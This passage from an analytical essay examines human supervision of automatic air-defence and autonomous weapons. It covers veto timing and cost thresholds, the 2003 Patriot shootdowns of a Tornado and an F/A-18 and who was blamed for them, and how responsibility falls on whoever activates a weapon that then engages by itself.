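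### Four conditions for a real veto

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, has suggested that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control, partly because they operate within tight limits, aim at munitions and let a person override them. Bode and Watts reply that an override is useful only if operators know what is happening around the weapon and understand how it selects targets. Their research suggests that operators often lack one or the other.

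To veto effectively, a supervisor needs enough time, independent information, the authority to stop the weapon and a working means of doing so. Time is usually the scarcest. Bode and Watts found reported response times of around six seconds for five close-in systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir-S1. The supervisor has less time than that to decide, because the track first has to appear and the supervisor then has to make sense of it. Scharre (2016) notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that, with supervised machines in general, some time will pass before a person understands that the machine is going wrong and works out what to do.

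Independent information matters to a supervisor, as it does to an approver, because a display that only repeats the weapon's mistake gives no reason to object. The French Crotale system has an infrared camera that, according to its manufacturer, can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, or a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. Radar can show only that something is there and whether it is following a flight plan.

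Authority means the supervisor can stop an engagement without first asking someone else. A supervisor who has to call for permission may use up most of the time available for a veto. Formal permission to veto may also have little effect if superiors have made it clear that they expect the weapon to fire.

Finally, the stop control must work before the shot becomes irreversible. It fails if the command reaches a remote weapon too late, or if it can only block later launches once an interceptor has been fired. All four conditions must hold during the same engagement, because an excellent camera doesn't help a supervisor who has one second left, and a full minute helps little if every source of information repeats the same error.

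People who are not at the console mostly determine whether a supervisor has the conditions for meaningful oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that these conditions are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, which makes them a matter for designers and buyers. This is persuasive for sensors, displays and stop controls, but less so for authority and workload, since a commander can still change the orders, add a second operator or keep the weapon in manual mode while friendly aircraft are nearby.

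### Calculating the veto window

If an interceptor cannot be recalled after launch, the supervisor can veto the engagement only until launch. The time available for a veto is at most the threat's remaining flight time, minus the time the computer takes to display the engagement and the time the interceptor needs to reach the threat.

People in Israel have between 15 and 90 seconds to reach safety after a rocket warning, depending on how far they live from Gaza, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*. This example uses those times as flight times, assuming that the warning sounds when the radar first detects the rocket. The other figures are also assumptions.

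| | Town near Gaza | Distant town |
|---|---|---|
| Time from warning to impact | 15 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Time to calculate and display the engagement (assumed) | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight time (assumed) | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Longest possible veto window | 7 seconds | 72 seconds |

Seventy-two seconds would be enough to look at a camera image and perhaps to call an air traffic controller. But a supervisor gets that long only if the weapon waits until the last useful moment to launch. If the software launches two seconds after displaying an engagement, the supervisor has two seconds in either case, despite the distant town's extra minute. Launching early can be sensible because it leaves time for a second attempt if the first interceptor misses, but whoever set the delay has determined how much the supervisor can do.

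A gun has even less time to spare. At an assumed speed of 250 metres a second, a mortar shell crosses the last 2,000 metres covered by C-RAM in eight seconds. If the gun waits four seconds for someone to check the target, it loses half the time it has to hit the shell. If it opens fire at 2,000 metres, the supervisor has to finish the check before the shell reaches that distance or interrupt a burst already under way.

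### More tracks than anyone can check

The calculation so far assumes one rocket. Suppose instead that twelve tracks appear at once, the window is ten seconds, and checking a track takes four seconds. The supervisor has time to check only two tracks, and the other ten engagements go ahead unchecked. If one of the twelve is a friendly aircraft and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from the others, the chance that the supervisor will check it in time is one in six.

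An approver facing the same twelve tracks would also be able to check only two. The other ten would get no interceptor unless the approver consented without checking them. This is the military case for automatic mode, and it is strong when most of the tracks are real rockets. The Jerusalem Post article likewise says that no human can realistically approve each interception when hundreds of missiles arrive together.

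If the weapon had enough consoles, a commander could assign six supervisors to the twelve tracks, so that each watched two. A better display might instead list the most doubtful track first. This would help when the software is uncertain, but not when it has confidently misidentified an aircraft, because that track would be near the bottom. Keeping the weapon out of certain sectors also protects aircraft without anyone having to check them, provided they stay where planners expect.

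The supervisor of a weapon has a duty to watch every engagement. But crews turn to automatic mode mainly for large raids, when the supervisor can examine the smallest share of the targets.

### When a veto is a mistake

A supervisor who stops the weapon can also get people killed, if the target was a real rocket. Whether a veto is justified depends on how likely the target is to be wrong and on what each error would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the target is wrong, *W* the cost of hitting a wrong target and *T* the cost of letting a real threat through. A veto is justified only if

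*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *T*.

Equivalently, the supervisor should stop the weapon only if *p* is greater than *T* / (*W* + *T*).

In a hypothetical case, a C-RAM supervisor on a base that has been under rocket fire all week sees a track heading for a crowded tent. The numbers here are assumptions. There is a 1 per cent chance that the track is a friendly helicopter carrying ten people, who would all die if the gun hit it. Otherwise it is a rocket, which will kill two people on average if nobody stops it. Letting the gun fire leads to 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, expected deaths. A veto leads to 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, expected deaths, almost twenty times as many.

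Suppose something about the track looks odd and the supervisor's estimate rises tenfold, to 10 per cent. Letting the gun fire would then lead to 1 expected death and a veto to 1.8, so the supervisor should still let it fire. A veto is the better choice only if the estimate is above 2 / 12, or about 17 per cent. After a week in which every track has been a rocket, a supervisor would need strong evidence to reach that figure in a few seconds, and the display may not show any.

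The gun will sometimes miss, but this does not change the threshold if it misses rockets and helicopters equally often. If the warning gives soldiers time to take cover, a rocket that gets through does less harm, so the threshold falls and the supervisor can veto on weaker evidence. The threshold also falls when more people are aboard the aircraft, to about 1 per cent for an airliner carrying 200. A supervisor near a civilian air route should therefore be much readier to stop the weapon than one who expects only rockets. The rule is a guide to prudence and does not replace the law of war, which separately requires that certain attacks be cancelled.

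Senior officers often decide how to weigh these costs long before a supervisor has to. After Iron Dome fired by mistake in March 2018, Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovich, head of Israel's air defence command, attributed the error to a deliberate setting, saying the system was "calibrated to be overly sensitive", and denied that there had been any human error (Israel Hayom, 2018). He said that protecting residents outweighed any dilemma and that the expense of interceptors played no part. Such a setting makes sense where mistakes usually only waste interceptors, but it would be dangerous where the usual mistake is to hit an aircraft.

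Other commanders may judge the supervisor more harshly, especially in hindsight. A supervisor who follows the rule when there is a 10 per cent chance that the target is a helicopter will let the gun shoot at a helicopter about one time in ten. Investigators will then know what the target was, and the decision to let the weapon fire may look careless even though it was the better choice given what the supervisor knew. Fair investigators would ask what the supervisor could have seen in the time available for a veto and what a veto would have risked.

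### Stopping one shot and switching the weapon off

The best argument for supervision is that an autonomous weapon can repeat an error, so a supervisor who is too slow to prevent the first shot may still prevent most of the others. Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous system by its damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before a human corrects it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and the delay before correction. In the most extreme case, a faulty weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

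Phalanx holds 1,550 rounds and can fire 4,500 a minute, so continuous fire would empty it in about 20 seconds. If a supervisor took five seconds to recognize a malfunction and stop the gun, it would have fired 375 rounds and have 1,175 left. A supervisor would have more time to stop a missile battery. An Iron Dome battery has three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page by CSIS, another Washington think tank. If a fault made a battery of 80 interceptors launch one every five seconds (an assumed rate), a supervisor who stopped it after half a minute would save more than 70.

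A veto can prevent harm only if the supervisor recognizes the fault and acts in time. A gun firing at an empty sky is obviously faulty, but a battery that engages a friendly aircraft during a real raid may appear to be working correctly. The battle watch captain above Gettysburg in the chain of command did not act in time.

A supervisor can stop a series of errors without being able to veto each shot. One example is the active protection system, which shoots down missiles aimed at a tank. SIPRI examined 17 models and found that all of them were designed to complete the whole engagement by themselves, because there is far too little time for a person to authorize or supervise it. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away, and at least one system reacts in under a millisecond. The crew inside the tank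 can still override the system or shut it down if there is a problem, which prevents further shots even though they cannot veto a particular one.

The commander of an air defence system can turn it off at any time, but might not be able to stop a particular missile six seconds after the radar detects its target. People often describe both powers as the ability to "stop the weapon". SIPRI, for example, writes that the commander can stop the system at any time.

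Switching the weapon off is also riskier than a veto, because it lets through everything that arrives until someone turns it on again, not just one possible threat. In the cost rule, *T* must then include all those threats, so a single suspicious track will rarely justify switching off. Returning Aegis or Patriot to manual control is less risky because the crew can still approve shots at targets they have checked, though they may not keep up with a large raid.

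A supervisor who can only switch the weapon off could not have prevented its first mistaken shot, so it would be unfair to judge them as though they could have vetoed it. They bear more responsibility if they recognize the mistake and have the authority to act, but leave the weapon running and it makes the same mistake again.

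## Who was blamed when supervised air defences made mistakes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Several inquiries examined why the console operators had not prevented the shootdowns. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's research into the human side of the incidents. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he counted eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

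### Patriot's automatic mode

In a Patriot battery, two soldiers watch radar screens in a truck-mounted control station, while a battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. The battery has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. The crew can also abort a missile in flight, so they can still veto an attack for a short time after launch (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

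The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it is far easier to mistake one object for another. In its guidance, the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for soldiers to direct each step, and the Army came to rely on it afterwards. In 1992 Hawley urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but he "got nowhere". He objected mainly that the mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

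### The British Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired in self-defence. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

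The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many models available worldwide. A descending Tornado that did not answer IFF queries met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The most likely cause was a power failure, since some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring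 battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace to compare with the symbol on their screen.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, and the two airmen would have survived. But the crew had reason to think that waiting would let a missile destroy their radar and perhaps kill them. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

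Sources differ on which mode the battery was in. Scharre writes that it was in a semi-autonomous mode and that an operator authorized the shot, which fits the Board's statement that the crew launched the missile. But Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic operation. If Scharre is right, the crew approved the shot that hit the Tornado, and the case belongs with supervised weapons only because the same crews, training and software served both modes. The case also shows how little the formal difference between approval and supervision can matter. Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

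The dead airmen were blamed first. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battalion during the war, wrote in *Blue On Blue* that another Patriot battery heard the airmen were at fault. He also reported that published accounts later said they had failed to switch on their IFF. The Board rejected the accusation. It found evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and concluded that he had not turned the system off, deliberately or by accident.

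US Central Command, which ran the war, also cleared the Patriot crew of negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. The British Board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

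### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers in standby, so a battery could select a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The danger was that an order to ready a launcher now amounted to an order to fire.

On 2 April, just after midnight, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk past Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened next. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. A second battery, nearer the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and thought it was being targeted, and each report made the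 operators more confident in the others.

Hawley instead attributes the classification error to a false missile track produced by electromagnetic interference between radars. In his account, Patriot's newer interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. Central Command's summary did not explain how operators could have confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

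The accounts also disagree on who fired. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the centre said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quoted Central Command's finding that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This finding fits Hawley's account better than the Post's. The tactical director therefore activated automatic fire, apparently without meaning to, and became a supervisor only after the missiles had launched.

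The crew could have checked the track by pressing a tab that showed whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs's Army sources said that the missiles were leaving the launchers before anyone could read the data. The screen gave the crew little reason for doubt, since it showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point on the battery's own position and confirmation from several other batteries. But those batteries used the same kind of radar, which was prone to the same error, so their confirmation was not independent.

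At another battery, about 100 miles to the south, the screens also showed White's wingman's aircraft as a ballistic missile while he was in the air. The officers there had more time because they were further from the front. They had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held fire. The next day the Echo Battery crew that had killed White saw fifteen apparent ballistic missiles on their screens at once and had lost contact with the command centre. They had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. If they are accurate, soldiers with the same equipment could catch the same error when they had time and a reason to look.

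An Army board of inquiry nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not terminate the engagement after launch, when the board believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding an obvious example of hindsight bias. The reported timing supports his view. White's father told reporters that, according to Navy officials, his son had radioed that he saw the launches, and that the missiles destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds. The director would have had roughly that long to realize that a battery had fired, doubt a track that everyone else had confirmed, and get the missiles aborted.

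Central Command's spokeswoman announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Hawley does not say whether the Army ever issued the reprimand, but the announcement suggests that it did not.

### Should the operators have doubted the symbol?

Suppose a real missile would have killed ten soldiers in Echo Battery, a modest assumption given that intelligence briefings had warned of chemical warheads. Hitting the F/A-18 killed one pilot. To minimise expected deaths, the crew should have vetoed the engagement only if the chance that the system had misidentified the track exceeded 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Patriot's error rate across its eleven American engagements was 18 per cent, well below that threshold.

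The decision to let the weapon fire was harder than that makes it look, because the operators were judging symbols on a screen, and Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war. There were few real Iraqi missiles, so by that count most missile symbols were false, and a sensible operator would have distrusted any ordinary one. The crew had been learning to do so for weeks, but according to Riggs's sources, the false track that misled them did not resemble any they had seen before.

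A quick check of the speed data would have been more useful than any estimate of probability, because it could have replaced a guess about the chance of error with near certainty. The veto failed here because operators lacked the few seconds they needed to use it. Commanders had introduced the launchers' standby setting to give operators a second look, but it did not provide that time.

### Causes from years before

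In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. Vane was initially concerned about what he called a "lack of vigilance" among operators, and the study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. But Hawley's team traced the operators' mistakes to earlier decisions by designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders. The team warned against blaming the crews too much, since they had done what their training and superiors encouraged.

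The team said designers first automated every function they could and left operators to handle whatever the machine did badly, without finding out whether people could do that job. It said crews who rarely saw the system fail then came to trust it too much. The Army's own board criticized the crews' "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for people "trained to such a limited standard". It also criticized both developers and users for a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

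The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions in the public summary of a classified report. Patriot had destroyed or probably destroyed all nine missiles it was supposed to stop, and the panel considered its missile defence a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. The panel judged that a "largely automatic" protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to conditions with so many friendly aircraft. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as in many training exercises, and that Patriot batteries were often isolated from other air defence units. It wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

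How far anyone can be responsible for these accidents depends partly on whether they were predictable. Scharre treats them as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when a complex system's parts interact in unforeseen ways and leave people little time to respond. *Machine Failing* (2024) disputes this, arguing that the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software in a fixed sequence that left users' feedback until nearly the end. By the time tests showed whether crews could cope, it was too late to change the fundamental design.

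There is strong evidence that the Tornado shootdown was predictable. Operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it, and crews and pilots knew the weaknesses of IFF. The F/A-18 shootdown was less obviously predictable, because Patriot radars produced the false tracks when several of them operated close together, which would have been hard to anticipate at the design stage. But the Army had warnings before White took off. According to an internal Army report that Riggs describes, a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, and nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

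These warnings weaken the claim that no human could fairly answer for the accidents. Someone decided not to fix a known defect, and someone failed to pass on a warning. But the published findings describe these as failures of organizations and do not identify the official responsible for each.

### What the military changed

The Air Force, which controlled the use of Patriot in the campaign, reacted first. After the second shootdown, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the specific engagement. Hawley noted that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. The rule was never tested, because no more ballistic missiles came.

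The Army later added Weapon Safe, a control that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from fully automated engagement. Weapon Safe replaced the practice of holding launchers in standby, so that firing no longer depended on an ambiguous order to get ready. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also lists satellite radio links for battalion command centres and software that identifies aircraft better. The British inquiry led to recommendations for IFF checks after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

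Training changed less. Instructors now covered incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but courses did not get much longer, and the Army kept moving soldiers to other posts before they had mastered the job. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He had come to think that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, a better veto button is not enough to make it fair to hold the supervisor responsible for using it.

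### Three accidents with automatic guns

Accidents with automatic guns are harder to use as evidence because much less is public about who was held responsible. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi anti-ship missile threatened the battleship USS Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett off Kuwait. Missouri released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. According to a Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War, Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which was in an automatic target-acquisition mode, fixed on the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away, without injuring anyone. A supervisor could hardly have interrupted such a short burst, but the crew could have acted beforehand to keep the gun from firing towards a friendly ship.

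In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the A-6 was still within the gun's range, though people often cite the case as a malfunction of an automatic weapon. Because the officer's mistake was in starting the gun, the case is a poor example of a supervisor failing to stop a weapon.

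In October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa. A military spokesman said soon afterwards that the gun seemed to have jammed before it opened fire uncontrollably. Some engineers and journalists suspected its computer, but the official explanation was mechanical failure. Accounts differ on whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode. Either way, it does not appear to have misidentified a target, and nobody beside it had a realistic chance to stop the fatal burst.

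| Case | Mode | Realistic chance to veto | Causes named | Persons sanctioned | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably semi-automatic; sources differ | About a minute, with no independent information | Broad classification criteria, rules, training, isolation, IFF, airspace planning | None | Launchers in standby; British IFF checks |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic once launchers were ready | Seconds | Misread or false track, mutual confirmation, breach of launch procedures | None announced; Army board recommended a reprimand | Air Force approval; later Weapon Safe, better radios and software |
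| Missouri, 1991 | Automatic | Almost none after firing began | Gun fixed on chaff | Unclear | Unclear |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Fired on an officer's order | Good before the order | Order given too early | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Disputed | None after firing began | Mechanical failure; some suspected software | Unclear | Unclear |

### Did supervisors become moral crumple zones?

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the operator takes the blame and the system escapes it. The Patriot cases fit the part about the system better than the part about the operator.

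Investigators did name operators' actions among the causes. Central Command's summary of the F/A-18 case said that soldiers had misidentified a jet and broken a procedure, but it did not explain why the equipment had misled them. Operators were also criticised, both in Vane's remarks about vigilance and in the recommended reprimand. That recommendation comes closest in these cases to a crumple zone, because the board faulted a man for not using his veto when he had about ten seconds to do so and every reason to believe the target was real.

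Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and it announced no discipline in either case. The British Board, Hawley and the Defense Science Board all criticized the system's design or operating concept. Public anger at the operators was limited. White's father, who had flown in the Vietnam War, told Riggs he feared low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical problems, and he later said he did not hold them responsible for his son's death.

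No designer, contractor or procurement official appears to have been punished either. In its release, the Army expressed regret for the deaths and presented Patriot's record as a success. The outcome was closer to a responsibility gap than to a crumple zone, though better investigation of the earlier decisions might have closed the gap. Such investigation is rare, and *Machine Failing* attributes this partly to the military operators who usually staff boards of inquiry. They want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, so they tend not to investigate how a system came to be designed as it was.

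The same work describes a clearer case of a crumple zone, though it involves no weapon. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Investigators found that the ship's touch-screen steering controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but the organizations and officials responsible for the software were not held to account. The crew's superiors may have been less forgiving because the crew were steering in peacetime and did not believe that a missile was about to kill them.

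The Patriot crews may therefore have been treated leniently partly because they were in combat, and partly because the victims served in allied forces whose own investigators understood the pressures. Families of civilians might have demanded more accountability. Cases in which a person approved the shot do not settle whether these factors explain the leniency, since the Navy cleared the captain of Vincennes and relieved the captain of Gettysburg.

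Two shootdowns by one weapon in one campaign cannot establish how armed forces generally treat supervisors, particularly if one of them involved an approver rather than a supervisor. They are also known in detail because they killed allied airmen, while near misses and errors that damage only property tend to leave little public record. The cause of even a serious accident can remain unclear. When friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) noted that most early accounts blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Until investigators establish which weapon fired, and in what mode, the incident is not evidence for or against the claim that supervisors take the blame.

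## Activating a weapon that then engages by itself

The tactical director in the F/A-18 case apparently activated automatic fire without meaning to, but most activations are deliberate. After someone activates a supervised weapon, nobody has to make another decision, and if the weapon can't be recalled, nobody can. In both cases, the person who activates the weapon agrees to a series of engagements before knowing what the targets will be or how many there are.

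### What the activator decides

Wood (2026), a philosopher, thinks people can responsibly use some weapons that nobody can recall. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for an attack, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. The person who activates the weapon works in the policy loop. The main rules cover what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and on what evidence.

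Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that recognizes its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. The person who activates it cannot fix this weakness, but can keep the weapon away from building sites or use it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks may still be in the fields. Some limits are physical. A drone carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. A timer can also switch the weapon off after an hour.

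The rules of evidence include the confidence level the software must reach before it attacks, how many sensors must detect the target, and which markings rule an attack out. Stricter rules can make the weapon useless. A tank on soft ground causes little vibration, so if the activator requires confirmation from the vibration sensor, the weapon may not attack real tanks. Switching that sensor off solves the problem but removes a safeguard. Phalanx crews make similar choices when they set the gun's speed limits and the sectors in which it may not fire.

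A commander usually has the authority to activate a weapon, but several people may have set its limits. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) explains that in Australia the government approves the deployment of a force, and a later decision to employ a weapon settles the targeting permissions, operating parameters and rules of engagement. An officer who turns on an automatic mode may therefore be working within limits that a headquarters chose days earlier. If those limits include a civilian air route, the headquarters made the more important mistake, although the officer should have questioned the limits if the route was marked on a chart in the control room.

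### Harpy, Kargu-2 and V2U

Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting munition, is the clearest example of a weapon that needs no human decision after launch. It dates from the early 1990s and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Suppose a crew launches a Harpy over an area where intelligence officers have reported air defence radars, and an hour later it destroys a radar beside a hospital. The weapon could not detect the hospital from the radar's signal. The crew did not choose that radar, so it makes little sense to ask why they thought it was a proper target. They can answer for sending the weapon over an area with a hospital in it, and for what they did to find out where the radars were. They have a good defence if the enemy moved the radar there after the launch. Using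 a Harpy is easier to justify than using a weapon that searches for vehicles or people, because civilians rarely operate air defence radars.

The US Navy once had a similar underwater weapon. Captor, which entered service in the late 1970s, was a mine that released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. The Navy said the mine could distinguish Soviet attack submarines from other traffic. Schieman points out in *The Soldier's Share* that any such system makes some errors, and that the people who laid the mine were responsible for when, where and how they used it. They also had to know whether the two countries were at war, because the mine could not detect that. If they left it active for too long, it might have sunk a Soviet attack submarine after a ceasefire.

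Much less is certain about the use of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, the Libyan government used it against supply convoys and retreating forces. Just Security explains that some analysts called it fully autonomous because it reportedly attacked without a data link to its operator. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

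A missing data link suggests that nobody could have called off the attack, but it does not show whether a person or the drone chose the target. An operator might have selected a truck on a screen and lost contact as the drone dived, or the drone might have found the truck by itself. The public evidence does not settle which happened. Miller (2025), an Australian philosopher, describes the Libyan case as one in which the drone found its own target, but he cites a news article about the UN report.

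Russia's V2U raises a similar difficulty. Ukrainian intelligence has described it as an autonomous loitering munition, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Just Security reports that it can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and that it can reportedly use artificial intelligence to find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine has good reason to study the weapon closely, but also some reason to make it sound alarming. Even a perfect account of the software would not reveal what a particular crew had told the weapon to attack, or where, and investigators would need those settings to judge whoever activated it.

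### Fifty encounters at one per cent

Suppose a weapon has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly attacking something each time it encounters a possible target. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* encounters without one is 0.99 to the power *n*. For 50 encounters this is about 0.61, so the chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 39 per cent. These figures are assumed. The table compares this weapon with one that errs a tenth as often.

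| Encounters while active | Chance of at least one wrong engagement, at 1% per encounter | At 0.1% per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

An approver would have decided separately at each of the 50 encounters and could explain each decision. The activator decides once, without seeing the vehicles, and so cannot say that a particular one looked like a tank. The activator can still explain why a 39 per cent chance of a wrong engagement was worth taking, given the purpose of the attack, the people nearby and the alternatives. If the operation could justify at most a 5 per cent chance, the activator should have ended the operation after about five encounters or found a much more accurate weapon.

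Area and duration therefore matter as much as accuracy. An activator who leaves the weapon on twice as long in the same traffic can expect about 100 encounters, and the chance of at least one error rises to 63 per cent. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the weapon as 99 per cent reliable, because its accuracy in each encounter has not changed.

Real errors may not be independent. Suppose the weapon works perfectly in 99 operations out of 100, but in the other, fog confuses its sensors and all 50 engagements are wrong. The average is still half an error per operation, but the chance of any error is now only 1 per cent, and when errors do occur, many people may be killed. Limiting the number of shots would greatly reduce the harm, as would a supervisor who could switch the weapon off after the first few. An activator who knows only the average error rate cannot tell which kind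 of risk they are taking.

The activator's responsibility also depends on how they got the figure. Suppose the true error rate near farms is 5 per cent, so the chance of at least one wrong engagement in 50 encounters is about 92 per cent. If the manual gives that rate and the activator did not read it, the activator should have known. If testers found the rate and their superiors never passed it on, most of the responsibility lies with those superiors, much as it did when the Army failed to tell Patriot units in Kuwait about the false tracks in Jordan. If nobody could reasonably have discovered the rate, the activator is responsible only for the 39 per cent chance that the known figure implied.

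Even a well-informed activator is partly at the mercy of luck. Two officers who activate the same weapon with the same settings take the same risk, but there is a 61 per cent chance that any one such operation will go without error. If they are responsible for the risk they accepted, they deserve the same judgment whatever happens. Inquiries, though, normally begin only after somebody has died. An armed force that wanted to judge the decision fairly would also have to review activations that ended well. (Whether accepting such a risk amounts to criminal recklessness is a separate question.)

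### How much risk is acceptable?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, borrow an idea from engineering to decide who is responsible when a weapon errs. A bridge has a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability its designers must achieve. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make it survive such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

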